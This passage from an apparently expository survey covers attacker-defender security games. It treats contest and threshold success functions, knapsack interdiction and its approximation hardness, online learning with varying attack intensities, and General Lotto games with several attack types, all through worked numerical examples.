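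When defence comes only in whole units, Thakoor and colleagues recommend starting with the proportional amounts rounded down. The defender then adds the remaining units one at a time, each to the target where it reduces the attacker's gain most. The defender also tries the reverse, starting with the amounts rounded up and removing units one at a time, and keeps the better result. In their tests, with 10 to 20 targets and 100 units of defence, this method did worse than random rounding in one instance out of about a thousand. It did better in 65 to 97 per cent of instances, depending on the attacker's budget.

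### Diminishing returns

In many attacks, the first hour of work achieves more than the tenth. A standard way to express this is the contest function

s(e, d) = e / (e + d)

An attacker who matches the defence succeeds half the time, and one who doubles it succeeds two thirds of the time.

A little more effort on a target raises the attacker's gain at the rate vd/(e + d)². If this rate were higher on one target than on another, the attacker could gain by moving effort to it. So at the best reply the rate has the same value λ on every target that receives effort, which gives

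e + d = √(vd/λ)

A target with v/d below λ gets no effort. The attacker's budget determines λ.

With equal defence, the formula makes e + d equal to 2/√λ on target 1 and 1/√λ on target 2. Effort and defence across both targets add up to 3, so λ = 1 and the attacker puts all its effort into target 1, for a gain of 4 × 1/2 = 2. With the proportional defence, e + d is four times as large on target 1 as on target 2, so e + d is 2.4 on target 1 and 0.6 on target 2, and the efforts are 0.8 and 0.2. The attacker succeeds a third of the time on each target and gains 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3.

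Neither side can improve on this outcome. The attacker's efforts are the best reply to the defence. If the efforts stay at (0.8, 0.2), a little more defence reduces the loss at the rate ve/(e + d)², which is 5/9 on both targets, so moving a little defence from one target to the other does not reduce the total loss. Moving more does not help either, because e/(e + d) is convex in d.

The same convexity makes the defender's whole problem convex. For any fixed division of effort, the attacker's gain is a sum of terms ve/(e + d), so it is convex in the defence. By the argument used for payoff-scaling protection, the attacker's best gain over all divisions of effort is convex too. The attacker could announce the efforts (0.8, 0.2) in advance and still get at least 5/3, whereas an attacker who announced a load in the three-item instance got nothing.

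The result generalises. Write V for the total value of the targets. If every target receives some effort, putting the best reply into the objective gives the attacker

V − (Σ √(vᵢdᵢ))² / (B + C)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared sum is at most V·B, with equality when defence is proportional to value. The value of the game is therefore V·C/(B + C), which is 5 × 1/3 in the example. It depends only on the total value and the two budgets, so dividing a target into smaller ones does not change it.

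Xu and Lui (2022), in *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game*, derive the proportional split for the more general function eᵃ/(eᵃ + dᵃ), with *a* between 0 and 1, when both players spend their whole budgets. The smaller *a* is, the less a larger budget helps. With *a* = ½, the attacker in the example, who still has half the defender's budget, gets 2.07 instead of 1.67.

### Thresholds and S-shaped curves

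Some attacks achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. If s is 1 when e ≥ d and 0 otherwise, the attacker again faces a 0-1 knapsack problem, with each target's defence as its weight, and computing the best reply is NP-hard. In the two-target example, equal defence lets the attacker take target 1 for a gain of 4. The proportional split prevents this and leaves the attacker a gain of 1. The defender can do no better, since at least one target must have a defence of 1 or less.

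But if the attacker's effort is 0.9 instead of 1, equal defence keeps the attacker out, while the proportional split still loses target 2. Thakoor and colleagues note that the proportional rule can therefore be worse than the best defence by an unlimited factor. They also bound the loss under the best defence. With n targets, let k be nC/B rounded down. The attacker always has enough effort to take the k most lightly defended targets, so the loss is at least the sum of the k smallest values. If the defender protects all targets equally, the attacker has enough effort to take only k of them, so the loss is at most the sum of the k largest values. For ten targets and an attacker with 35 per cent of the defender's resources, k is 3.

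Between smooth diminishing returns and a sharp threshold lie S-shaped curves, where returns first rise and then fall. One example is e²/(e² + d²). Take two targets worth 1 each, with one unit of defence on each:

| Attacker's total effort | All on one target | Split equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

An attacker with little effort to spend concentrates it on a few targets, and spreads it over more as the budget grows. In general, the attacker's best reply leaves at most one target on the part of its S-curve where returns to effort are rising. If there were two, the attacker could gain by moving effort from one to the other. Almost every target therefore gets either a serious attempt or nothing, and the attacker must choose which targets to attack. A steep S-curve is nearly a threshold, so this choice can be as hard as a knapsack problem.

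A penalty for failure can also lead the attacker to concentrate on one target, even when returns to effort diminish everywhere. Lee Quan's undergraduate thesis, *Effective Cost Allocation for Deterrence of Terrorists* (2007), studies two targets and an attacker who must use a fixed budget of effort on them. The attacker receives a reward for each success and incurs a penalty for each failed attack. The thesis's examples use the success probability (1 − exp(−r))/(1 + exp(−r)), where r is the ratio of effort to defence on a target. Suppose that the reward and the penalty are both 4 and each target has one unit of defence. With 2 units of effort, the attacker's expected value is 2.1 from attacking one target and −0.6 from splitting the effort equally. With 6 units, it is 4.0 from attacking one target and 6.5 from attacking both. Even a small effort exposes the attacker to the full penalty, so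 attacking a target weakly is worse than leaving it alone.

### When defence needs a minimum investment

The defender can face a threshold too. A camera system, for example, may be useless until the defender has paid for its control room. Suppose that in the contest example the first t units of defence on any target provide no protection, and only the units beyond t count as d. The defender can spend these t units on each target or leave target 2 open. If target 2 is open, the attacker takes it with very little effort and uses the rest on target 1.

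| Warm-up t | Best defence of both targets | Defence of target 1 only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 0.6 | 2.78 | 2.67 |

The figures are the attacker's gains. At a warm-up of about 0.55, the best defence switches from covering both targets to giving one up. A defender who ignored a warm-up of 0.6 and kept to the split (1.6, 0.4) would waste everything spent on target 2 and lose 3. The attacker's reply is still easy to compute, but the defender's problem is no longer convex. With many targets, the defender has to decide which ones to defend before dividing the money among them.

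An open target also creates a small technical problem in the contest, because the attacker has no exact best reply to it. Any positive effort captures the target and zero effort does not, so the attacker can always do slightly better by spending slightly less on it. The defender likewise had no exact best defence under weight-raising protection with a price.

### Easy replies and convex problems

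Knowing whether the attacker's reply is easy to compute does not settle whether the defender's problem is convex. All four combinations occur:

| | Attacker's reply is easy | Attacker's reply is NP-hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender's problem is convex | contest, s = e/(e + d) | payoff-scaling, s = 1 − x if e ≥ w, otherwise 0 |
| Defender's problem is not convex | proportional success, s = e/d up to 1 | threshold, s = 1 if e ≥ d, otherwise 0 |

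With proportional success, the attacker's reply is easy to find, but a search that makes only small improvements is not generally guaranteed to find the best defence. The proportional rule avoids that search.

Layers of protection can also make the defender's problem non-convex. If an attacker must get past a border check and then a lock, the chance of success is a product of two probabilities, and a product of convex functions need not be convex. In *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier prove that the problem stays convex if the logarithm of each layer's breach probability is convex in the money d spent on that layer. This holds for exp(−d) and 1/(1 + d) but fails for 1 − d, which is why the earlier example with two backup generators was not convex. Their attacker strikes only the asset with the highest expected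 damage, so the effort is fixed.

### When effort has a price

An attacker with a fixed budget and no other use for it will spend all of it, so defence can redirect the attacker but not deter it. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, instead let the attacker choose how much effort to make and pay for each unit. They assume that the chance of success rises with effort and falls with defence, with diminishing returns to both, and that enough defence reduces it to zero. The defender spends money on both defence against attack and protection against natural disasters.

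In one of their examples with a single target, the chance of success is e/(10(e + d + h)), where h is the target's inherent security before anyone spends money on it. If the attacker values success at u and each unit of effort costs 1, the best effort, when it is positive, is

e = √(u(d + h)/10) − d − h

This is the contest formula again, with λ equal to the price of effort. For h = 1 and u = 100, it gives the following results. The last column shows what a defender would expect if the attacker's effort did not respond to the defence.

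| Defence | Attacker's effort | Chance of success | Chance if effort stayed at 2.16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.16 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% | 1.8% |

A modest defence makes the attacker try harder, to make up for some of the lost chance of success. Beyond 1.5 units of defence, extra effort is less worthwhile, so the attacker cuts back, and at 9 units gives up. A defender who treats the effort as fixed overestimates the benefit of a small investment and underestimates that of a large one. The attacker's reaction also depends on u, the value of success. With h = 1, the attacker ignores the target if u is 10 or less. If u is between 10 and 40, any defence reduces the effort. Effort rises at first only if u is above 40.

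Zhuang and Bier also prove that the defender does at least as well by moving first and showing the defence as by keeping it secret, if the attacker has a single best reply. Suppose that a successful attack in the example above does 200 in damage to the defender. If both players choose in secret, then in equilibrium the defender chooses 3.44 units of defence and the attacker chooses 2.22 units of effort. The attack succeeds 3.3 per cent of the time, and the defender's expected damage and spending add up to 10.1. If the defence is visible, the defender spends 9 and the attacker stays away, so the total is 9.

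This differs from the earlier advice to hide a random removal because the defender here chooses an amount of protection on a continuous scale. The attack's chance of success is convex in that amount, so a random level of defence protects less on average than a fixed level with the same mean. The defender therefore has no reason to randomise, and so has no random choice to hide.

The effect on protection against natural disasters depends on the defender's costs. If every unit of spending costs the same, protection against attack and protection against disasters do not affect each other. If each extra unit costs more than the last, spending more on one leaves less for the other, so the attacker's reaction also changes how well the defender prepares for disasters. Zhuang and Bier present these results as qualitative insights because the success functions are hard to estimate in practice.

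### Several targets and two budgets

*Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (*Decision Analysis*, 2017) describes a game in which both players divide a budget among several targets. The players may value the targets differently, and each target has some inherent security. When the defender moves first, the total marginal effect of defence is equal across targets in equilibrium. This total includes the direct effect of spending, which is added protection against the current attack, and the indirect effect of the attacker shifting effort to other targets. When the players' interests are exactly opposed and the attacker's best reply is unique, the indirect effect is zero for very small changes, because the attacker's effort already maximises the defender's loss. When the players value targets differently, the defender has to take the indirect effect into account.

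In the model, wrongly assuming that only one target will be attacked raises the defender's expected losses. In the contest example, the best defence against an attacker who puts all the effort into a single target is (2, 0), because even then target 1 yields 4/3 and target 2 yields at most 1. The defender expects to lose 4/3. But an attacker who can divide the effort needs very little of it to take target 2, and gets nearly 7/3 in total. This is 40 per cent more than the attacker gets under the proportional split, and it is also more than under equal defence.

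Results from the 2017 model also suggest that the most valuable target should get a larger share of a small defence budget than of a large one. Inherent security can explain this. Suppose that each target in the contest example starts with half a unit of protection. The best total protection is still proportional to value where the budget allows, so the defender puts all of a budget of 0.5 into target 1. Target 1 gets 95 per cent of a budget of 2, and 84 per cent of a budget of 7. An attacker with a larger budget spreads it over more targets. In tests on infrastructure and city data, attackers put less effort into targets that the defender valued highly, because those were better protected.

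Xu and Lui assume that the players choose simultaneously, and that each has a budget limiting total effort and a price per unit of effort. They study the contest function and also a product form, in which the chance of success is the attack's effectiveness times the share that the defence lets through. The product form extends payoff-scaling protection to an attacker who chooses effort. If both effectiveness functions have strictly diminishing returns, the game has exactly one equilibrium. If they are linear, there can be several equilibria at certain budgets. One player's payoff is the same in all of these equilibria, while the other's varies.

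In the product form, both players concentrate on the most valuable targets, and the defender may leave some of the attacked ones undefended. Among the targets that both players choose, the defender always spends more on the more valuable ones, but the attacker need not. It depends on how the percentage reduction from each further unit of defence changes:

- If each unit removes the same percentage of what is left, as with exp(−d), the attacker spends equally on all the defended targets. With values of 4 and 1 and 2 units of defence, the defender spends 1.69 and 0.31, which reduces both targets to a remaining value of 0.74.
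- If later units remove a smaller percentage, as with 1/(1 + d), the attacker spends more on the more valuable targets.
- If later units remove a larger percentage, the attacker spends more on the less valuable ones.

A defender who assumes the most valuable target will face the strongest attack can therefore be wrong, even when both players agree on the targets' values.

More resources can also hurt the attacker. Suppose a single target is worth 36, and each unit of effort costs the attacker 3 and the defender 1. With no limit on effort, the attacker uses 2.25 units in equilibrium and the defender uses 6.75. The attacker wins a quarter of the value, which is 9, and spends 6.75, for a net gain of 2.25. If the attacker has only 1 unit, the defender needs only 5. The attacker then wins a sixth of the value, which is 6, and spends 3, for a net gain of 3. The defender's total cost also falls,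 from 15.75 to 11. Xu and Lui describe the unlimited case as an arms race. The limit helps the attacker because the defender knows the attack will stay small. An attacker with more resources cannot credibly promise this.

### When the number of strikes varies

A simpler kind of effort is the number of targets the attacker can hit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, call this number the attack intensity and let it change from round to round. A botnet, for instance, can disable more servers as it takes over more machines. Outside circumstances set the intensity before the defender moves, and the defender knows only how likely each intensity is. As before, the attacker sees the coverage probabilities and strikes the most attractive targets.

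To see why the odds matter, suppose that one guard covers three targets worth 4, 3 and 3, and that the players' interests are exactly opposed. The attacker strikes either one target or all three:

| Coverage | Loss from one strike | Loss from three strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5/11, 3/11, 3/11 | 2.18 | 6.55 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 6 |

The first row is the best coverage against a single strike, as in the earlier game. An attacker with three strikes hits everything, so the guard should stay where protection saves most. The best coverage switches from the first row to the second when the chance of a triple attack passes 60 per cent. The problem is convex, as it was with a fixed number of strikes.

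In the general model the players may value targets differently, and the defender's problem is no longer convex. The 2026 paper writes it as a mixed-integer program, with a cut-off for each possible intensity. Binary variables mark the targets that the attacker strikes, and the constraints ensure that these include every target above the cut-off and none below it. The model breaks ties at the cut-off in the defender's favour.

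The paper also covers a defender who does not know the odds and has to learn over T rounds, while the number of attackers, their preferences and their intensities change arbitrarily. It measures success by regret, the difference between what the best fixed coverage in hindsight would have earned and what the defender earned. A defender who always plays the best coverage against past attacks can do badly, because an opponent can predict each choice and exploit it. Adding random noise to the record of past attacks before each choice keeps expected regret proportional to √T. With a hundred times as many rounds, total regret grows about tenfold, so average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

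A defender who sees only how many attacks hit each target, and not who made them, can achieve the same rate with a different algorithm, which calculates the payoff of every candidate coverage from the payoffs of a small set of basic coverages. Each round therefore gives information about every candidate. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general, even if the defender learns every attacker's preferences and intensity after each round.

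## What do extra dimensions of attacker effort add?

So far the attacker has had one scarce resource, whether the model called it capacity, effort or a number of strikes. Real attackers have more to decide and more to run out of. "Extra dimensions" can mean three different extensions, which change the attacker's problem in different ways:

| Extension | What the attacker decides | Attacker's problem |
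| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of intensity | how hard to hit each target, from a short list | multiple-choice knapsack |
| Scarce resources | which targets to hit within separate limits on time, skill and equipment | multidimensional knapsack |
| Kinds of attack | which method to use on a target | choice among methods, each facing its own defence |

With levels of intensity, each target has a list of options with their own profits and weights, and the attacker may pick at most one option per target. Take the three-item instance again, with profits (4, 3, 3), weights (4, 3, 2), removal costs (2, 1, 1), capacity 4 and budget 2. Suppose the attacker can also make a quick raid on item 3, which yields 2 for 1 unit of capacity. The attacker can combine this raid with item 2 for a total profit of 5. Removing item 1 used to limit the attacker to 3, but now allows 5, so the defender does better to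 remove item 2 or item 3, which limits the attacker to 4. The attacker's problem is hardly any harder, because the table method still works, with a few more options to compare in each cell.

The kind of attack matters when a defence stops one method but not another. For example, a lock doesn't stop a phishing email. If every defence stopped all methods equally, the methods would just be more options on the target's list.

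Limits on extra kinds of resource have their largest effect on the computation, because they can make a good removal much harder to find. Suppose the three-item attacker has 5 units of time instead of 4. Items 2 and 3 then fit together, and the best removal leaves the attacker with a value of 4. Now suppose the items also need 1, 2 and 2 units of equipment, and the attacker has only 3. No two items fit together any more, and removing item 1 again limits the attacker to a value of 3. An extra limit never helps the attacker, because it can only rule out sets of items.

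### Packing under two limits

For a fixed number of limits, the table method still solves the attacker's problem, but it needs a column for each combination of remaining capacities, so two capacities of 1,000 give about a million columns. A second limit is a greater obstacle to approximation, because the ordinary knapsack problem has an FPTAS but the version with two limits has none unless P = NP. Yu and Chau (2013), in *Complex-Demand Knapsack Problems and Incentives in AC Power Systems*, trace this result to a reduction from the equipartition problem, which is to decide whether half of the numbers in a list add up to half of the total.

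The reduction turns each number w into an item with profit 1 and weights w and m − w, where m is the largest number in the list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 5, the items weigh (1, 4), (2, 3), (4, 1) and (5, 0). The capacities are 6, which is half the list's total, and 4. Each item's two weights add up to 5, so any pair of items weighs 10 in total, which equals the sum of the capacities. A pair therefore fits only if it fills both capacities exactly, so its numbers must add up to 6. The attacker can take two items because 1 + 5 = 6. If the list could not be split into two pairs with equal sums, the attacker could take only one item.

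When every profit is 1, an FPTAS would give exact answers in polynomial time and so would solve an NP-complete problem. This argument doesn't apply with a single limit and equal profits, because the attacker just takes the lightest items.

The problem has a PTAS for any fixed number d of limits. Bringmann, Kulik and Węgrzycki (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximating Vector Knapsack*, describe the usual method. It tries every choice of the q most profitable items in the load, then solves a linear program that may split the remaining items. At most d items are split. Dropping them loses at most d times the profit of the least profitable of the q chosen items, which is at most a fraction d/q of the load's total profit.

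For two limits and an accuracy of 10 per cent, this takes about n¹⁸ steps. Bringmann and colleagues reduce it to about n⁵, partly by building the guess from two halves and matching them. They also prove that the two-limit problem is about as hard as k-SUM, the problem of deciding whether k of n given numbers add up to zero. At 10 per cent accuracy, k is 9. A much faster algorithm for either problem would therefore lead to a much faster algorithm for the other.

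### The 4/3 barrier

A second attacker budget makes approximation harder still when there is also a defender. Chen and colleagues prove that if the attacker has two budgets, even when the defender has only one, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a removal within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best, unless P = NP. With one attacker budget, their PTAS gets as close to the best removal as the defender likes.

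The proof starts from 3-hitting set, an NP-complete problem. The input is a list of triples of elements and a number k, and the question is whether some set of k elements includes at least one element from every triple. For example, if the triples are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} and k = 1, the answer is yes, because element 2 is in both triples.

Each element and each triple becomes an item with profit 1. If we call the attacker's two resources time and equipment, the example becomes:

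| Item | Time | Equipment | Removal cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Element 1 | 10 | 1,110,990 | 1 |
| Element 2 | 100 | 1,110,900 | 1 |
| Element 3 | 1,000 | 1,110,000 | 1 |
| Element 4 | 10,000 | 1,101,000 | 1 |
| Triple {1, 2, 3} | 109,990 | 1,001,010 | 2 |
| Triple {2, 3, 4} | 100,000 | 1,011,000 | 2 |
| Available | 111,100 | 4,332,900 | 1 |

In general, element i takes 10ⁱ units of time. The attacker has E units of time, where E is ten times the sum of the elements' times. A triple takes E minus the total time of its three elements. Each item also needs equipment, equal to Q minus the item's time, where Q = 10E. The attacker has 4Q − E units of equipment. Removing an element uses 1 unit of the defender's budget of k, and removing a triple uses k + 1, so the defender can remove only elements.

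The proof then determines when the attacker can take four items:

- Five items never fit, because each needs at least 0.9Q of equipment and the attacker has less than 4Q.
- The time and equipment of any four items add up to 4Q, which is also the sum of the two capacities. The time limit says that the four items take at most E. The equipment limit says that they need at most 4Q − E of equipment, which means that they take at least E in time. So they must take exactly E.
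- Elements alone take far too little time, and two triples take too much. The four items must therefore be one triple and three elements whose times add up to exactly what the triple leaves. Because the times are different powers of ten, only the triple's own elements do.

The attacker therefore gets 4 if all three elements of some triple remain, and at most 3 otherwise. In the example, if the defender removes element 1, elements 2, 3 and 4 remain, and together with their triple they fill both capacities exactly. If the defender removes element 2, the attacker comes closest with elements 1, 3 and 4 and the triple {2, 3, 4}. That load takes 111,010 units of time, 90 below the limit, and 4,332,990 units of equipment, 90 too many. Without the equipment limit, the load would fit, and removing element 2 would not hold the attacker to 3.

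Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a factor below 4/3. If some k elements hit every triple, the best removal leaves at most 3, so the algorithm's removal leaves less than 4, and therefore at most 3. The elements it removes then hit every triple, which is easy to check. If no k elements hit every triple, this check fails whatever the algorithm returns. The algorithm would therefore solve 3-hitting set.

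### What the second budget changes

The hardness proofs for a single capacity also required the attacker to fill the knapsack exactly. The capacity kept the weight from exceeding the required total, and the profit target kept it from falling short. An approximation algorithm may miss the profit target by a few per cent, so the weight may fall short of the total. The second budget replaces the profit target with a hard limit. The profits then only have to count items, and a good approximation can distinguish three items from four.

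The same construction gives a stronger bound than the one Chen and colleagues state, though this bound is derived here from their proof and is not a published theorem. Replacing each triple with a pair turns 3-hitting set into vertex cover, and the attacker is given 3Q − E units of equipment. By the same argument, the attacker can take three items if both elements of some pair remain, and at most two otherwise. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor below 3/2.

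### Algorithms for a fixed number of budgets

For any fixed number t of attacker budgets, Chen and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a removal within a factor t + ε of the best. The best achievable factor for two budgets is therefore between 3/2 and 2, ignoring the ε. They leave open whether an algorithm can achieve a factor that does not grow with t.

The PTAS for one budget works because, among sets of large items with roughly the same profit, the attacker can always use the lightest. With two budgets, there may be no lightest set. If one set needs 1 unit of time and 3 of equipment, and another needs 3 of time and 1 of equipment, the better choice depends on what else the attacker wants to take.

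Chen and colleagues therefore round the weights for every resource except one. This leaves a limited number of rounded combinations, and the best set for each is the one that uses the least of the unrounded resource. They also give the attacker slightly more of the rounded resources, so that rounding does not rule out any real load. This extra capacity can greatly increase the attacker's gain. Suppose two equally valuable items each take 2 units of time and 2.1 of equipment, and the attacker has 4 units of each resource. Only one item fits, but with 5 per cent more equipment both do, and the gain doubles. Chen and colleagues prove that extra capacity of this kind multiplies the attacker's gain by at most t, apart from a small rounding error, which is where the factor t comes from.

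Extra defender budgets hinder approximation much less than extra attacker budgets do. If the attacker has only one budget, the problem still has a PTAS when the defender has several, such as separate limits on money, staff and vehicles. Each additional defender budget adds at most one to the number of small items whose partial removal the PTAS has to cancel. With ε = 0.1, that number is at most 34 for one defender budget and 36 for three, and each cancellation raises the attacker's gain by at most about 1 per cent of the optimum.

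But the number of defender budgets has to be fixed. Suppose the items are the junctions on a road map, and for every road the defender has a budget that lets them remove at most one of its two ends. If the attacker can carry everything left, the defender wants to leave as few junctions as possible. The junctions left must include at least one end of every road, so the defender has to find a smallest vertex cover, a problem that has no PTAS unless P = NP.

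Weninger's pricing algorithm also extends to t attacker budgets, with a slightly weaker factor of 1 + t + ε. It again assumes an attacker who can split items. With t budgets, this attacker needs to split at most t items, so the fractional load consists of items taken whole and pieces of up to t others. An all-or-nothing attacker could take either all the items taken whole or any one of the split items, and the best of these t + 1 loads is worth at least 1/(t + 1) of the fractional load.

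Each resource has its own price, and an item's rent is the sum of these prices, each multiplied by the amount of that resource needed to attack the item. With two resources, we can draw the prices as points in a plane, where each item's rent equals its profit along a line. The bound on the attacker's gain changes linearly between these lines, so the algorithm only has to check the origin and the points where two lines cross or a line meets an axis. For 100 items, there are at most 5,151 such points with two resources and at most 176,851 with three. At each point, the algorithm solves one ordinary knapsack problem for the defender.

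The table compares the two algorithms for ε = ½. The running times omit constants and logarithmic factors, and those for Chen and colleagues' algorithm are based on Weninger's estimate that the exponent is roughly t/ε²⁺²ᵗ.

| Attacker's budgets | Chen and colleagues: factor | Time | Weninger: factor | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | n¹⁶ | 2.5 | n³ |
| 2 | 2.5 | n¹²⁸ | 3.5 | n⁴ |
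| 3 | 3.5 | n⁷⁶⁸ | 4.5 | n⁵ |

Even n⁵ is slow for several hundred items, but the algorithm is usable for small problems with two or three resources. Weninger tested only the version with one capacity, where the results were much better than the guarantee. It is not yet known whether this also holds in practice with several capacities. The guarantees are quite loose. In the 3-hitting set example, the attacker gets 3 after the best removal and never more than 4, so removing nothing satisfies both guarantees.

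### Partial protection removes the barrier

The 4/3 barrier no longer applies if the defender can use payoff-scaling protection. The attacker's best reply to a defence is then a knapsack problem with the same t limits and lower profits. For fixed t, the PTAS for that problem is a best-response oracle with an error factor ρ arbitrarily close to 1. As described earlier, such an oracle is enough to find a defence within the same factor ρ of the best, so the defender's problem also has a PTAS.

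This conclusion follows from combining two published results. In the full version of their paper, Chen and colleagues prove the oracle result for any number of budgets, but use it only as a step towards finding whole removals for a defender who may overspend. They do not combine it with the PTAS for the attacker's problem.

A variation on the earlier example shows why the hardness proof no longer works. It has the same four elements and budget of 1, but every three elements form a triple, so there are four triples. Removing any one element leaves a complete triple, and the attacker gets 4. With payoff-scaling, the defender can protect each element to the degree ¼. Every load of four items contains three elements, so it loses ¾ of a unit and the attacker gets 3.25. The defender is now solving a fractional version of the hitting set problem, in which elements can be partly chosen. Linear programming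 solves that version easily.

| Attacker's budgets | Whole removal | Payoff-scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | PTAS but no FPTAS | FPTAS |
| 2 | 2 + ε, nothing below 3/2 | PTAS |
| any fixed number t | t + ε | PTAS |

The negative results in the table assume P ≠ NP. Even under payoff-scaling, adding a second attacker budget rules out an FPTAS that also estimates the value of the game. With a defence budget of 0, that value is the attacker's best load under two limits, which has no FPTAS by the equipartition argument. If the capacities are modest, the defender can avoid approximation by using the table method as an exact oracle. If the attacker can split items, the pricing formula gives a single linear program of ordinary size, however many budgets the attacker has.

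### Unlimited budgets and overspending

The guarantees of t + ε and 1 + t + ε help little when the number of attacker budgets is large. For this case, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that allows the defender to exceed the budget. It finds a good payoff-scaling defence, then removes every item whose protection is at least a threshold α, as described earlier for one budget. With several defender budgets, this rule multiplies the spending on each by at most 1/α. The attacker's gain is at most ρ/(1 − α) times what the best removal within the original budgets would allow.

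| Threshold α | Spending, as a multiple of each budget | Attacker's gain, as a multiple of the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | at most 4 | at most 1.33ρ |
| 1/2 | at most 2 | at most 2ρ |
| 3/4 | at most 1.33 | at most 4ρ |

A defender can therefore get below the 4/3 barrier, but the guarantee requires more than four times the budget. In the example with four triples, every element has a protection level of ¼. A threshold of ¼ removes all four elements at four times the budget, and the attacker can then take only one triple. Any higher threshold removes nothing, and the attacker gets 4.

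The method works for any number of budgets on either side. The algorithm does not need a list of the defender's constraints, as long as it can find a violated one when there is one. But the guarantee weakens as ρ grows, and ρ may be large when the number of attacker budgets is unlimited. For example, suppose the attacker wants as many points in a network as possible, and has a budget for every link that allows at most one of its two ends. The attacker's problem is then to find the largest set of points with no links between them, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a constant factor unless P = NP. The overspending result is most useful when the attacker has many constraints but a best response that is easy to approximate. Levels of intensity are an example, since "at most one option per target" is a separate constraint for every target.

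### Several kinds of attack

In the knapsack models, an attacker with several resources needs all of them for each target, whereas an attacker with several kinds of attack may need only one to succeed. *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden, 2025) gives the example of a network that has to withstand malware, denial-of-service attacks and social engineering, each of which calls for a different defence.

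A General Lotto game is a variant of Colonel Blotto in which both players may randomise and have to keep to their budgets only on average. Whoever commits more resources to a contest wins it. Let α be the attacker's budget divided by the defender's. In equilibrium, the defender's chance of success is

L(α) = 1 − α/2 if α ≤ 1, and 1/(2α) if α > 1.

Paarporn and colleagues extend the game to several types of resource. To hold a target, the defender must at least match the attacker in every type. The formula for L stays the same, but α becomes the sum of the budget ratios for all the types. If the defender has twice the attacker's budget in every type, the defender succeeds 75 per cent of the time with one type, 50 per cent with two and 33 per cent with three. In the equilibrium they construct, the attacker uses only one type at a time, more often one in which it is relatively strong. The defender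 doesn't know which type the attacker will use, so it raises all its defences together.

In that model, each defence works against only one kind of attack. In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026) let a defensive resource work against several kinds, with a different effectiveness against each. The defender therefore also has to decide how to divide each resource among the kinds of attack.

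Suppose the attacker has a budget of 3 for phishing and 1 for malware. The defender has 2 units of a specialist resource that works only against phishing, and 4 units of a generalist resource that is fully effective against malware and 80 per cent effective against phishing. If the defender uses the generalist resource only against malware, then α = 3/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 and the defender succeeds 29 per cent of the time. The defender does best by using about 45 per cent of the generalist resource against phishing. The effective defences are then 3.43 against phishing and 2.21 against malware, α falls to 1.33 and the success rate rises to 38 per cent. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn find that this flexibility helps most when specialist resources are scarce.

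Although the generalist resource is more flexible, one extra unit of the specialist resource is worth about 1.25 extra units of it, as long as the defender is using the generalist against both kinds of attack. At the best division between the two, a little more of the generalist resource helps equally against either attack, and against phishing it does 80 per cent of what the specialist resource does.

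For any number of attack types, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn give a lower bound on what the defender can guarantee and an upper bound on what the attacker will allow. They prove that the bounds are equal for two attack types with one specialist and one generalist resource. They do not prove this in general, but the bounds differed by less than 3 × 10⁻⁸ in a test with five types.

Their argument for two types in fact appears to work for any number. The upper bound comes from an attacker who picks type i with probability pᵢ, and it depends on the quantity

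Σ pᵢ² zᵢ/Yᵢ

where zᵢ is the effective defence against type i and Yᵢ is the attacker's budget for it. The attacker wants this sum to be small and the defender wants it to be large. For a fixed division of the defence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a minimum of 1/α, where α is the sum of the ratios Yᵢ/zᵢ. The sum is convex in the probabilities and linear in the division of the defence, so a standard minimax theorem says that the order of the two choices makes no difference. The defender's best division is therefore the one that minimises α, which is also the division behind the lower bound, and the two bounds are equal.

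The problem of finding that division is convex, so adding kinds of attack does not create a computational barrier like the one created by adding knapsack budgets. The Lotto attacker must meet its budget only on average and has no indivisible targets to pack, whereas a burglar with one van and one night must fit indivisible targets within strict limits.
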